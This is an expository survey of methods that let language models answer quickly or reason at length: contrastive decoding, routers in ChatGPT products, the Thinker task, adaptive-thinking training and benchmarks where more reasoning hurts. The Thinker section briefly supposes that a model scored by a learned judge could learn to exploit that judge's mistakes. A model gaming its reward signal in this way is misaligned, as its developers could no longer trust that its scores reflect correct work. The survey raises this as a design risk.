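Contrastive decoding also works on tokens, but it combines the predictions of two language models instead of training a verifier. Li, Holtzman and colleagues (2022), in *Contrastive Decoding*, called the large model the "expert" and the small one the "amateur". Small models are more prone than large ones to repetition and wandering off topic, so a token that both models favour may be a bad habit that the expert shares with the amateur. A token that only the expert favours is more likely to reflect something the amateur hasn't learned. The method therefore subtracts the amateur's log-probability from the expert's:

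score = log p(expert) − log p(amateur)

In an example from Li and colleagues, a text has already mentioned Honolulu and Hawaii, and the correct next token is "1961". The expert gives "1961" a probability of only 0.10 and tends to repeat the place names. In the table below, that 0.10 and both probabilities for the nonsense token "NetMessage" come from the paper, and the other three probabilities are illustrative.

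| Token | Expert's probability | Amateur's probability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawaii | 0.30 | 0.40 | −0.29 |
| 1961 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 2.30 |
| NetMessage | 0.000000003 | 0.00000000000008 | 10.5 |

Subtraction ranks "1961" above "Hawaii", but it ranks "NetMessage" above both. The expert gives "NetMessage" a probability near zero, but the amateur gives it an even lower one, so the ratio between them is enormous. To prevent this, the method considers only tokens to which the expert gives at least a tenth of its highest probability. Here the minimum is 0.03, which excludes "NetMessage", so the method chooses "1961".

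The cut-off also protects easy tokens that both models get right. After "unic", both give the ending of "unicorn" a probability of about 0.99, so its score is close to zero and many bad tokens would score higher without the cut-off. The cut-off removes those tokens because their probabilities are all below a tenth of 0.99, which leaves the correct ending as the only candidate.

Li and colleagues designed the method for open-ended writing, such as stories and news. O'Brien and Lewis (2023), in *Contrastive Decoding Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, applied it to reasoning with a softer formula:

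new logit = (1 + β) × expert's logit − β × amateur's logit

This is equivalent to multiplying the expert's probability for each token by (expert's probability / amateur's probability)^β and then rescaling. The value of β can change which token wins. With the numbers in the table and β at 0.5, "1961" gets 0.10 × √10, or about 0.32, and "Hawaii" gets about 0.26, so "1961" wins. With β at 0.25, the values are about 0.18 and 0.28, so "Hawaii" wins.

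O'Brien and Lewis used LLaMA-65B as the expert and a model with 1.5 billion parameters as the amateur. On GSM8K, the expert's score rose from 51.0% to 57.7% with β at 0.25, but fell to 44.6% with β at 1. The amateur added only about 3% to the computation. In a sample of 100 problems, answers produced with contrastive decoding had fewer missing reasoning steps and fewer misread questions, but more arithmetic errors. The method slightly lowered scores on two tests of factual recall and brought no consistent benefit on GSM8K when the expert answered without chain of thought.

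Contrastive decoding uses an expert and a weaker amateur, but it isn't a dual-output system because the amateur never writes an answer that the system could use. The amateur serves only as an example of what to avoid. If the amateur would get a question right and the expert would get it wrong, a good judge could pick the amateur's answer, whereas contrastive decoding may push the expert further away from it. A more accurate fast answer normally helps a dual-output system, but a more capable amateur can make contrastive decoding's results worse. O'Brien and Lewis found that an amateur with 7 billion parameters lowered the expert's score.

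Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LightReasoner*, use the same contrast to train the expert, which can then work without the amateur. Both models predict each next token in the expert's solutions to school maths problems. At every position, the method measures how far apart the two sets of predictions are, using a quantity called the Kullback-Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(expert) × log [p(expert) / p(amateur)]

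D is the contrastive score averaged over every token in the vocabulary, weighted by the expert's probabilities. D was below 0.1 at about 60% of positions, meaning that the two models' predictions were nearly the same. It was above 0.4 at only about 20% of positions. The method trains the expert on these positions alone and shifts its predictions towards the tokens on which it most outscores the amateur.

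The training requires no answer key. It took half an hour for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small maths model, while ordinary training on the model's own correct solutions took four hours. The model's score on GSM8K rose from 42.5% to 70.6%, only slightly above the 69.2% it reached with ordinary training. Its average over seven benchmarks rose from 42.4% to 54.2%, compared with 50.1% from ordinary training.

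The method barely changed the scores of models already trained to follow instructions. The average for the instruction-trained version of the same model went from 67.7% to 67.8%, and that of a larger one fell from 73.2% to 72.7%. Without an answer key, the training can also reinforce the expert's mistakes, because when the expert and the amateur make different mistakes, their disagreement can be mistaken for expertise. Wang and colleagues try to limit this by using easy problems and only the first 128 tokens of each solution.

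### Routers and reasoning modes in products

The best-known commercial router arrived with GPT-5 in August 2025. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) describes a router that chooses between a fast model for most questions and a slower one that reasons through hard problems. It chooses based on the type of conversation, its complexity, the need for tools and explicit requests such as "think hard about this". OpenAI continued to train the router on signals including measured correctness, how often people preferred a response, and when users switched models themselves. Only measured correctness directly shows whether an answer was right, because people may prefer a response for its style and can switch models only if they suspect that something is wrong.

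*GPT-5 Takeoff Encounters Turbulence* notes that OpenAI did not disclose how it built GPT-5's router. Fortune (2025) reported that many users had thought GPT-5 was a single model and that many critics blamed the router for the backlash to the launch. Developers complained of worse performance, and users also missed older models that OpenAI had removed.

Over the following year, OpenAI gave users more control over the choice. When GPT-5.4 was current, The Decoder reported that ChatGPT had a new menu with up to three options: Instant for quick answers, Thinking for complex tasks and Pro for the most powerful models. Automatic switching had moved to a separate settings menu, but TechRadar found that it was still on by default. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 in ChatGPT* still described Instant as part of "a single auto-switching system".

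By late 2026 this had changed for many paying users. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 and other models in ChatGPT*, people choose how much ChatGPT thinks, and on the Plus and Pro plans Instant doesn't automatically move to a higher thinking level for complex requests. Typing "think harder" doesn't change the level either, although GPT-5's router checked for such requests. ChatGPT can still switch automatically for safety reasons. For harder questions, users of the free plan and the cheaper Go plan can select an option called Think.

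Automatic routing still exists in workspaces that organisations manage, according to OpenAI's help pages. In the GPT-5.5 period, OpenAI let the administrators of these workspaces send the router's reasoning requests to a smaller thinking model. The model behind a router's "slow" route can therefore change while the router stays the same, and evidence about when deliberation helps may then no longer apply.

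When a person picks ChatGPT's thinking level, no automatic judge makes that choice, and ChatGPT isn't a dual-output system in the sense used here. The person acts as a router if they choose before asking, and as the judge in a cascade if they read a quick answer and then ask again at a higher level. They know what the answer is for and how much a mistake would matter, which an automatic router has to estimate. But they may not realize that a question is harder than it looks, as with the bat-and-ball puzzle.

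OpenAI is also making the difference between fast and slow answers less visible. In the GPT-5 card, it announced a plan to combine the fast and reasoning models into one. In a later update to GPT-5.6 Sol, it brought the tone and behaviour of Instant and Thinking closer together, so that a higher setting would feel like the same model taking more time. With GPT-6, ChatGPT may begin a response while it continues thinking, then add more detail in the same reply, so nothing has to choose between a fast and a slow answer. OpenAI still offers a choice of models, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* recommends Astra for the hardest projects and Sol for everyday work.

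Usage limits also affect which answer people get. The Chinese technology site ifanr reported in *ChatGPT即将到来的大更新，为何让老用户集体破防* (2026) that from December 2026, advanced reasoning would share a usage allowance with OpenAI's work and coding agents on the Plus, Pro and Business plans. Instant chat would not count towards it. Heavy users may therefore choose a fast answer to save their allowance, even when they expect the slow one to be better.

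## How can one model be trained to give both answers?

Most of the systems described so far combine separate models or add a judge to an already trained model. A developer can also train a single model to give the fast answer, judge it and, if necessary, give the slow one. Chung and colleagues did this with an exercise they named the Thinker task.

The Thinker task uses reinforcement learning. The model answers many questions, a program scores the responses, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. Usually the whole response gets a single score, so if a model makes three mistakes before it reaches the right answer, training rewards the mistakes too. Chung and colleagues think this is a likely cause of the long, repetitive reasoning of models such as DeepSeek R1, so they divided the response into steps and scored each one separately.

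### The four steps

1. **Fast answer.** The model answers in at most 1,000 tokens. It earns 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.
2. **Verification.** The model checks its fast answer in at most 6,000 tokens and ends with Yes or No. It earns a reward if the verdict is right.
3. **Slow answer.** A prompt states that the fast answer was wrong and asks for another. The model has up to 6,000 tokens and again earns 1 or 0.
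4. **Summary.** The model condenses a correct slow solution into at most 1,000 tokens. It earns a reward if the summary reaches the same answer and resembles what the model might write as a fast answer.

All four steps take place in one conversation, so the model can read what it wrote earlier. The rewards do not carry over between steps, so a wrong fast answer earns nothing even if the slow answer later corrects it.

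During training, the program uses an answer key to decide what happens after verification. If the fast answer is correct, the exercise ends. If it is wrong, the model goes on to the slow step, whatever its verdict was. In use there is no answer key, so the model's own verdict determines whether the slow step runs, which makes the trained model a cascade that serves as its own judge. The summary step never runs in use.

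In training, the model is told that its fast answer is wrong only when it is, so it gets no practice at keeping a correct answer. In use, it is also told this whenever it has mistakenly rejected a correct answer, and it may often replace that answer with a wrong one.

### Rewarding the judge

The verification reward depends on p, the share of recent fast answers that were correct. A verdict of Yes on a correct fast answer earns 1 − p, a verdict of No on a wrong one earns p, and a wrong verdict earns nothing.

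Suppose p is 0.25. The table compares this reward with a simpler one that gives 1 for every right verdict. The "fairly good" judge accepts 80% of correct answers and rejects 70% of wrong ones.

| Judge | Average Thinker reward | Average simple reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always Yes | 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 | 0.25 |
| Always No | 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875 | 0.75 |
| Fairly good | 0.281 | 0.725 |
| Perfect | 0.375 | 1.00 |

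Under the simple reward, a judge that always outputs No scores higher than the fairly good one, because most fast answers are wrong. A model could therefore learn to reject every fast answer, and the cascade would produce a slow answer to every question. Once p passed 0.5, the model could instead learn to accept every fast answer and never deliberate.

The Thinker reward removes both temptations. If the judge accepts a share a of the correct answers and rejects a share b of the wrong ones, its average reward is:

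p(1 − p)(a + b)

A judge that ignores the answer has a + b = 1, whether it always outputs Yes, always outputs No or chooses at random. It can get a higher reward only by distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. However, the reward doesn't depend on whether the slow answer would be better, so rejecting a wrong fast answer gets the same reward even when the slow answer is also wrong.

### Results

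Chung and colleagues compared the Thinker task with ordinary reinforcement learning on the same 129,000 maths questions. The table gives average accuracy on eight benchmarks, most of them in mathematics, as reported in the first version of their paper.

| Model | Before training | Ordinary training | Thinker, full cascade | Thinker, fast answer only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.8% | 24.9% | 27.9% | 26.8% |
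| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B | 35.3% | 45.9% | 49.8% | 37.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B | 39.7% | 54.4% | 58.9% | 45.5% |

The version that Chung and colleagues published at the NeurIPS conference has different figures for the two smaller models. Qwen2.5-1.5B goes from 25.6% to 27.3%, and DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B from 45.9% to 51.0%. Qwen's fast answers alone, which beat ordinary training in the earlier version, now score slightly below it, at 25.2%. That is still a good result, since these answers were limited to 1,000 tokens and ordinary training allowed 8,000.

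In the first version, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B improved most on GPQA Diamond, a set of four-option science questions, where its score rose from 25.7% to 36.1%. Guessing would give about 25%, so the model did little better than chance after ordinary training. Without GPQA Diamond, its average gain falls from 3.9 to about 3.0 points.

The full cascade can use 13,000 tokens on one question, and its responses were generally longer than those of the ordinarily trained model, so it doesn't save computation. Much of the extra length came from the model repeatedly checking, during verification, an answer it had already approved. A higher token limit probably wouldn't have helped the ordinary method catch up, because Chung and colleagues found that the ordinary method got its best results on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B with 8,000 tokens.

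The evidence for larger models is limited because the 7-billion-parameter run was preliminary, and Chung and colleagues ended it before the Thinker model had finished improving. All the training questions were in mathematics, where a program can check answers against a key. Without a key, a developer would have to use a learned judge to score the answers, and the model could learn to exploit the judge's mistakes.

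### How slow answers teach fast ones

The summary step is meant to pass on what the model has worked out slowly. Its reward is:

R = 1 (if the summary gives the slow answer) + c × log P(summary | fast prompt)

P is the probability that the model would have written this summary in response to the fast prompt, and c is 0.001. The logarithm is negative, so a less likely summary gets a lower reward. If a summary has 400 tokens with an average log-probability of −0.5, the reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. At an average of −1, the reward is 0.6.

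The penalty adds up over the tokens, so a very short summary gets only a small penalty. This may be why the models sometimes still wrote almost nothing but the answer. To prevent this, Chung and colleagues gave no reward to summaries shorter than about 300 tokens.

The summary prompt repeats the original question, so the model practises writing a short, correct solution to a question it has just got wrong. Chung and colleagues hypothesise that this makes a good fast answer more likely next time. To test this, they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B without the summary step. Its fast accuracy was 24.8%, compared with 26.8% with the step, while its final accuracy was almost the same (27.84% without the step and 27.85% with it). The summary therefore seems to improve the fast answer, and the slow step seems to make up the difference when the summary is missing. Each figure comes from a single training run,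 so some of the two-point gap could be chance.

Very poor fast answers also make the slow answers worse, though the later steps can recover from mediocre ones. In another test, Chung and colleagues took the fully trained DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-1.5B and gave it fast answers from earlier stages of its training. Final accuracy fell from 49.8% to 36.3% with answers from before training began, but only to 49.2% with answers from an early stage, even though just 28.9% of those were correct.

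One of the paper's examples shows why the starting point matters. The question asks for the perimeter of a hexagonal swimming pool surrounded by a path that is 2 metres wide and has an area of 36 square metres. The fast answer is 6√3 − 12, which is negative. During verification, the model works out how the path's width affects the sides of the hexagon, and the slow step uses this to reach the correct answer, 18 − 4√3, or about 11 metres.

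The other question is to compute a long product, which equals 1. The fast answer is 1/2. The verification step correctly rejects it, but its output suggests that the product tends to zero because many of the terms are less than 1. The slow step uses this suggestion and answers 0.

The model writes the slow answer after reading the fast answer and the verification, in response to a prompt for an alternative, so the two answers are not independent. A disagreement between them is a weaker warning than in parallel selection, where the slow route does not receive the fast answer as input.

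### Expert iteration

The idea that slow thinking can train fast thinking is older than the use of reasoning in language models. Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, applied it to Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The "apprentice" is a neural network that suggests a move at once. The "expert" is a tree search, which explores possible continuations by simulating thousands of games. They improve each other in a loop called expert iteration:

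1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a set of positions.
2. The expert searches from each position and records how often it tried each move.
3. A new apprentice learns to predict these records.
4. The expert uses the new apprentice to decide which moves to explore first, which makes the search stronger. The loop then starts again.

In step 3, the apprentice learns more than the expert's final choice. If the search spends 6,000 of its 10,000 simulations on one move and 3,500 on another, the targets are 0.60 and 0.35, which shows that the second move is also promising. In step 4, the search adds a bonus to its estimate of each move:

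bonus = 100 × apprentice's probability / (number of tries + 1)

If the apprentice gives a move a probability of 0.4, the move starts with a bonus of 40, which falls to 0.4 after 99 tries. The apprentice's intuition therefore guides the search at first and matters less as evidence accumulates.

A search guided by a trained apprentice won 97% of its games against the same search without one. The apprentice made the search half as fast, but this was a good use of the time, since the plain search won only 56% of games when given twice as many simulations. Later apprentices comfortably beat earlier experts. After further training, the search won 75.3% of its games against MoHex 1.0, a former champion program, when both used 10,000 simulations per move. Google DeepMind independently developed the same method for AlphaGo Zero, its Go-playing program.

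Hex is an easy setting for such a loop because the rules determine who has won each simulated game. Anthony and colleagues therefore needed no expert games or answer key. For most questions, there are no such rules for checking the conclusions a language model reaches by reasoning for longer. If the model trains on its own wrong conclusions, it will learn to give them faster.

### Training away the written reasoning

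In *Distilling System 2 into System 1*, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a language model, without an answer key, to skip its reasoning. They had Llama-2-70B-chat answer each question several times by a slow method and kept the majority answer. They discarded the reasoning and any question without a majority, then trained the same model to give the majority answer directly.

On one task, the model had to join the last letters of two words. Its direct answers were right 30.0% of the time before training and 98.0% afterwards, although the slow method that supplied the training answers scored only 44.5%. The trained model could outperform the slow method partly because the majority vote removed many errors from the training answers. Training on unfiltered slow answers gave 87.5%. Training on the task helped even without slow answers, since using the model's own direct answers, with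 the same filter, gave 69.5%.

The method also produced a fast judge. Yu and colleagues started with a slow procedure for comparing two chatbot responses, which lists criteria, scores each response on them and combines the scores. It used about 2,100 tokens per comparison, while the trained model gave its verdict in four. The trained model agreed with human preferences 58.4% of the time, compared with 49.1% for the slow procedure, and changed its verdict less often when the order of the responses was reversed (12.2% of the time instead of 30.4%). The filter probably explains much of this improvement, because it kept only comparisons on which the slow judge chose the same response in both orders. In a cascade, a judge this brief would need very little computation compared with the slow answer.

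The method failed on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With written reasoning, the model got 52.8% right. After training to answer directly, it got 7.1%, no better than the 7.6% it had scored without that training. Only 56.8% of the training answers matched the answer key, but that can't account for so low a score. The model seems to have needed to write out the intermediate steps.

The Thinker task avoids this problem because its fast answer can include up to 1,000 tokens of reasoning. The summary step shortens the reasoning but doesn't remove it. Whether a model can learn to answer fast may therefore depend on how long the fast answer can be.

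### Letting the model choose its own mode

A model trained on the Thinker task always gives a fast answer first. Other methods train a model to decide, from the question alone, whether to think at length. The model writes this decision as its first token, so these methods build a router into the model and spend no computation on verification.

*AdaptThink* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) trains models that normally write their reasoning between two markers. Such a model can skip straight to the solution by beginning with the closing marker. The training reward is 1 for a correct answer, plus a small bonus δ for skipping the reasoning. With δ at 0.05, training favours skipping when it lowers accuracy by less than five percentage points. For example, if thinking gets a question right 90% of the time, the model should learn to skip if skipping gets it right 87% of the time, but to think if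 skipping gets it right only 80% of the time.

Fang, Ma and Wang (2025), in *Thinkless*, first trained a model to imitate two others, one that reasons at length and one that answers briefly. The model learned to begin each response with a token that announces the style. Reinforcement learning then taught it which token to choose. A correct short answer earns 1, a correct long answer earns 1 − γ, and a wrong answer of either kind earns −1. If short answers are right with probability s and long ones with probability l, short answers earn more on average when:

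s > l × (1 − γ/2)

If γ is 0.1 and long answers are right 90% of the time (l = 0.9), short answers must be right more than 85.5% of the time to earn a higher average reward. The two rules differ most on questions the model gets wrong in either mode. AdaptThink still gives a bonus for skipping the thinking, while Thinkless gives −1 in both modes and so doesn't encourage the shorter answer.

Both groups trained the same starting model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B.

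| Method and benchmark | Accuracy before and after | Average tokens before and after | Questions answered with thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdaptThink, GSM8K | 79.0%, 83.1% | 978, 480 | 13.1% |
| AdaptThink, MATH-500 | 80.6%, 82.0% | 4,887, 1,782 | 23.2% |
| AdaptThink, AIME 2024 | 29.4%, 31.0% | 12,073, 6,679 | 59.6% |
| Thinkless, GSM8K | 83.5%, 84.2% | 1,919, 624 | 13.3% |
| Thinkless, MATH-500 | 86.1%, 81.8% | 5,675, 2,555 | 51.6% |
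| Thinkless, AIME 2024 | 28.0%, 27.3% | 18,063, 7,099 | 100% |

The same model has different "before" scores, so the two groups must have tested it under different conditions, and the table can't show which method is better. It does show that both models think more often on harder benchmarks. MATH-500 and AIME both contain competition problems, but AIME's are much harder.

Choosing a mode explains only part of the reduction in tokens. Thinkless used the long style on every AIME question and still wrote 61% fewer tokens, so its reasoning must have become shorter. The choice also doesn't clearly explain AdaptThink's gains in accuracy over its starting model, which had not had the same extra training on maths problems. When Zhang and colleagues trained the starting model with a length penalty and no option to skip reasoning, average accuracy rose by 2.0 points, compared with 2.4 for AdaptThink.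 The option to skip mainly reduced average length, which fell by 53% with AdaptThink and 25% with the length penalty.

The size of the bonus, δ, controls the trade-off between accuracy and length. With no bonus (δ = 0), AdaptThink raised average accuracy by 5.5 points and cut length by 33%, and the model still skipped its reasoning on 70% of GSM8K questions. With δ at 0.1, it cut length by 64.5%, but accuracy fell by half a point.

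Fang and colleagues also compared Thinkless with a separate router, a 7-billion-parameter model that rated the difficulty of each question. The router did slightly better on GSM8K, with 85.9% of answers correct and fewer tokens used. On AIME, it sent fewer than half of the questions to the reasoning model, and 16.7% of answers were correct, compared with 27.3% for Thinkless. Fang and colleagues attribute this to the router's lack of information about what the other models can do. A model trained on its own successes and failures has better information, but it must be retrained whenever its abilities change.

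### Keeping both modes in use

The main difficulty in this kind of training is that the model may stop using one of its modes. *Learning When to Think* (2026) explains that a mode with a small advantage appears more often in training, so it earns more rewards and becomes more common still. The other mode then disappears before the model can learn where it would have been useful.

AdaptThink has this problem from the start, because a reasoning model almost never skips its reasoning unprompted. Zhang and colleagues therefore force half of the training responses to skip the reasoning and the other half to include it. *When2Think* (2026) uses the same even split and lets the model choose after training.

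In Thinkless, the problem arose because a standard training method averages over the tokens in each response. The choice of style is one token, so it has a weight of about 1/500 in a 500-token response and 1/5,000 in a 5,000-token response. Training adjusted the choice much faster for short answers, so within 120 updates the model had almost stopped giving long ones. Fang and colleagues fixed this by giving the choice a constant weight of 1/1,000.

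A much larger weight can make the model favor long answers too early. Short answers are often poor at first but improve with training, so the model stops using them for questions that it could soon have answered correctly with them. With the smaller weight, the model first used more long answers, then returned to short ones as they became more accurate.

Later methods use other remedies. *Learning When to Think* has three modes and penalises the model for using them too unevenly. *AdaThinking-E* (2026) trains the token that selects the mode separately from the rest of the response. Another paper titled *Learning When to Think* (2026), on models that process images and text, generates the fast and slow responses before training begins. Training a model only on which responses are preferable may not be enough. In *Ada-RS* (2026), this left a model thinking on every request, and it became selective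 only when the researchers also filtered the training examples for efficiency.

*Stable Adaptive Thinking via Advantage Shaping and Length-Aware Gradient Regulation* (2026) describes a model that skips its reasoning on up to 77.6% of MATH-500 questions. The better evidence that it chooses well is that it beat the original model in either fixed mode at every level of difficulty. The paper also cites the model's higher accuracy on the questions where it skips than on those where it thinks. That comparison can overstate how well the model chooses, because the skipped questions are probably easier. The comparison between PRIME's two routes has the same flaw.

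The two modes can also be hard to keep apart. *Path-Lock Expert* (2026) examines released models that let the user switch reasoning off. Their "no-think" answers were longer than those of models trained only to answer directly, and still contained words typical of reasoning. AdaptThink had a milder form of this problem. When its 7-billion-parameter model skipped the reasoning section, 4.2% of its solutions contained words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively", compared with 0.9% before training.

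## When is the slow answer better, and when is it worse?

A judge can be more accurate than always using the better kind of answer only if the fast and slow answers are each sometimes right when the other is wrong. Suppose the fast answer is wrong on 20% of questions and the slow one on 10%. If the slow answer fails only where the fast one also fails, a perfect judge gets 90% right, the same as always using the slow answer. The judge can still save money by accepting good fast answers, but it can't raise accuracy. If the mistakes are unrelated, both answers are wrong on only 2% of questions (0.20 × 0.10), and a perfect judge gets 98% right. The average benefit of deliberation is therefore a poor guide to whether a judge is worth having, because it doesn't show how often the fast answer is right when the slow one is wrong.

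### Training a fast style and a slow style

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) looked for such questions by training two versions of the same model, one toward intuitive answers and one toward step-by-step answers. For each of ten well-known mental shortcuts, cognitive scientists wrote a question with one valid answer of each kind. GPT-4o used these examples to generate 2,000 questions with paired answers. The step-by-step answers were much longer, and a model trained on them might have learned only to write more, so the researchers had GPT-4o even out the lengths, to averages of 82 and 84 tokens. Experts then checked the pairs and revised about a fifth of the responses.

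Ziabari and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B to answer in a fast style and a slow style, then tested them on 13 benchmarks. They used preference training, in which a model learns to make one answer in a pair more likely than the other. The preferred answer was the intuitive one for the fast style and the step-by-step one for the slow style. The table shows averages for Llama under one of their two training methods.

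| Type of task | Before training | Slow style | Fast style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic (6 benchmarks) | 79.8% | 82.8% | 76.3% |
| Symbolic (2 benchmarks) | 89.1% | 90.0% | 88.6% |
| Common sense (5 benchmarks) | 74.5% | 71.6% | 75.4% |

The slow style was better at arithmetic and slightly better at symbolic tasks such as joining the last letters of words. On SingleEq, a set of one-equation word problems, it got 94.4% right, compared with 77.2% for the fast style. The fast style did better on all five common-sense benchmarks, mostly because the slow style did worse than the untrained model. The fast style scored only about one point above the untrained model. When Ziabari and colleagues mixed fast and slow preferred answers in different proportions, accuracy shifted gradually from one style's level to the other's.

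Some of the slow style's common-sense "mistakes" are debatable. The slow model chose "encourage quiet behavior" when asked what a kindergarten teacher does before nap time, where the answer key has "tell a story". It chose "laughter" over "fight" when asked what happens if you surprise an angry person. The first answer is reasonable, though most people wouldn't give it. On questions like that, the fast style may be better at guessing what people would say, which isn't necessarily the right answer.

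The two models also differ less in speed than their names suggest. Both could reason in a first stage, where their responses were about equally long. The slow model wrote more only when asked for its final answer. The experiment therefore compares an intuitive style with an analytical one, and provides less evidence about what happens when a model cannot reason before answering.

### Choosing by entropy

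Ziabari and colleagues then combined the two trained models by parallel selection, with a formula as the judge. The formula uses entropy, a measure of how uncertain a model is about its next token:

H = −Σ p × log p

The sum runs over every token in the vocabulary, and p is the token's probability. If one token is certain, H is 0. If two are equally likely and the rest impossible, H is about 0.69. For each answer, the method takes the average entropy over all tokens and the variance, which measures how much the entropy jumps around. It divides each figure by the total for the two answers, so that the two shares add up to 1, and computes:

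score = w × share of average entropy + (1 − w) × share of variance

The judge picks the answer with the lower score. Suppose the fast answer has an average entropy of 0.3 and a variance of 0.5, while the slow answer has an average entropy of 0.5 and a variance of 0.3. The fast answer then has 0.375 of the combined entropy and 0.625 of the combined variance. If w, the weight on entropy, is 0.4, the fast answer scores 0.525 and the slow answer scores 0.475, so the judge picks the slow one. If w is 0.6, the scores swap and the judge picks the fast one. Fast answers tended to have lower average entropy and slow answers lower variance, so the choice of w partly sets a general preference for fast or slow answers.

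The best value was 0.4. At that value, the combined Llama system beat the original Llama on 12 of 13 benchmarks under one training method and on 11 under the other. The combined Mistral system beat the original Mistral on 11 and 12, respectively.

This result isn't strong evidence for the judge, because it compares the judge with the untrained model rather than with the better of the two styles. Using the slow model for arithmetic and symbolic tasks and the fast one for common sense, without considering entropy, would also have beaten the original Llama on 12 of 13 benchmarks. The exception is a coin-flipping task, where training hurt both styles. The number of wins therefore can't show that entropy picks the right answer for each question. Entropy may mostly distinguish between kinds of task, which a router could do with half the computation.

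### Tasks on which more reasoning hurts

Ordinary reasoning models also do worse on some tasks when they think for longer. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) tested models on six tasks from psychology on which deliberation makes people perform worse. Chain of thought considerably lowered models' accuracy on three of the tasks and had mixed effects on the other three. The largest drop, 36.3 percentage points, was from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which doesn't reason by default, to o1-preview, which does. Those are different models, so reasoning may not account for the whole drop.

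In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) varied the length of reasoning within one model in two ways. In the controlled setup, they told the model how much to reason, from no tokens to thousands. In the natural setup, they didn't specify a length, but collected five responses to each question and compared the short ones with the long ones.

The simplest task begins with a sentence such as "You have an apple and an orange", adds up to five irrelevant snippets, such as statements about probability, and then asks how many fruits you have. The answer is always 2. Claude Opus 4's accuracy was nearly perfect with little or no reasoning, but fell to between 85% and 90% as it reasoned longer. It fell to about 80% when the distractors were Python code. With five distractors, DeepSeek R1 dropped from 70% on its shortest responses to 30% on its longest, but only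 in the natural setup. OpenAI's o3 was steadier, and on the Python version it improved with more reasoning in the controlled setup.

The natural setup is weaker evidence because difficulty with a problem may cause the model to write a long response. That could explain R1's collapse and the results on logic-grid puzzles, where long responses were consistently worse in the natural setup but results were mixed when the researchers set the budget. It can't explain Claude Opus 4's decline at counting, which happened in both setups.

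Models can also do worse when a question looks familiar. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous paradoxes. One describes a room of n people with a 50.7% chance that two of them share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is 1. Models often mistook this for the Birthday Paradox and began working through it. In the controlled setup, o3 did better when the question contained more distractors, apparently because they hid the resemblance. A router that sends complicated-looking questions to the slow route would make the wrong choice here.

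In a more realistic task, the models predicted students' grades from their habits. Study hours had by far the strongest correlation with real grades (0.73). As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions relied less on study hours and more on sleep and stress, which sound plausible but predict little. Giving it examples of other students with their grades largely fixed this. An operator who has past cases to put in the prompt may therefore not need to avoid the slow answer.

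Accuracy on standard arithmetic benchmarks, however, stayed high with long reasoning. Gema and colleagues built their tasks to find failures, so the results show that long reasoning can do harm, but not that it often does.

Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2025), in *S1-Bench*, tested 22 reasoning models on deliberately easy questions. According to the abstract, the outputs were on average 15.5 times as long as those of small conventional models. The reasoning models often found the right answer early but kept generating text, and some made many errors.

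Further reasoning can turn a right answer into a wrong one. Caldarella, Talon and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Past the Answer*, measured how often this happens in models that reason about images. They stopped each piece of reasoning before the first line and after every line, and made the model answer immediately each time. They counted the reasoning as harmful if any of these early answers was right and the final one was wrong. This happened on 11% of multiple-choice questions and 24% of questions with free-form answers.

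These rates probably overstate the problem. A response with 30 lines gets 31 chances to be right, and some of the correct answers will be lucky guesses. Caldarella and colleagues reply that guessing should be easier on multiple-choice questions, which had the lower rate. That is a fair point, but the free-form questions also had more chances if their reasoning was longer. Nobody could use the early answers in practice without knowing which line to stop at. Methods that stop the reasoning sooner cut wasted text by up to half but didn't prevent the harmful cases.

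### Which effects persist in 2026?

Most of these models are now old. The best recent evidence comes from *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), which tested 18 models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic at high and low reasoning effort. It used 544 questions that people find easy, in groups of four close variants. In the scores below, a model gets credit for a group only if it answers all four variants correctly on four tries each.

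| Model | Maths and symbols, low effort | Maths and symbols, highest effort | Vision, low effort | Vision, highest effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 57.2% | 98.3% | 83.7% | 90.2% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 57.2% | 96.0% | 84.3% | 81.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 55.1% | 97.5% | 66.8% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 95.8% | 97.5% | 81.8% | 77.3% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 85.5% | 93.3% | 62.1% | 47.9% |
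| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.7% | 83.3% | 58.3% | 62.4% |

Reasoning greatly improved some models' results on maths and symbols but helped far less with vision. Across all 18 models, it raised scores by an average of 28.5 points on following strict constraints and 1.9 points on counting objects in a picture. Three models in the table did worse on vision at the highest reasoning effort. The vision scores are uncertain by about 8 to 13 points either way, so only Hydrogen's drop is large enough to take seriously, and one such drop among 18 models could be chance.

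Low effort still includes some reasoning. Gemini 3.6 Flash scored 14.9% on vision with its reasoning at the minimum, 30.5% at low effort and 29.2% at high effort. A little reasoning helped the model see what was in the image, or at least report it, but more reasoning didn't improve the score further. This may be because reasoning works on what the model has already taken from the image, so it can't recover an object the model missed.

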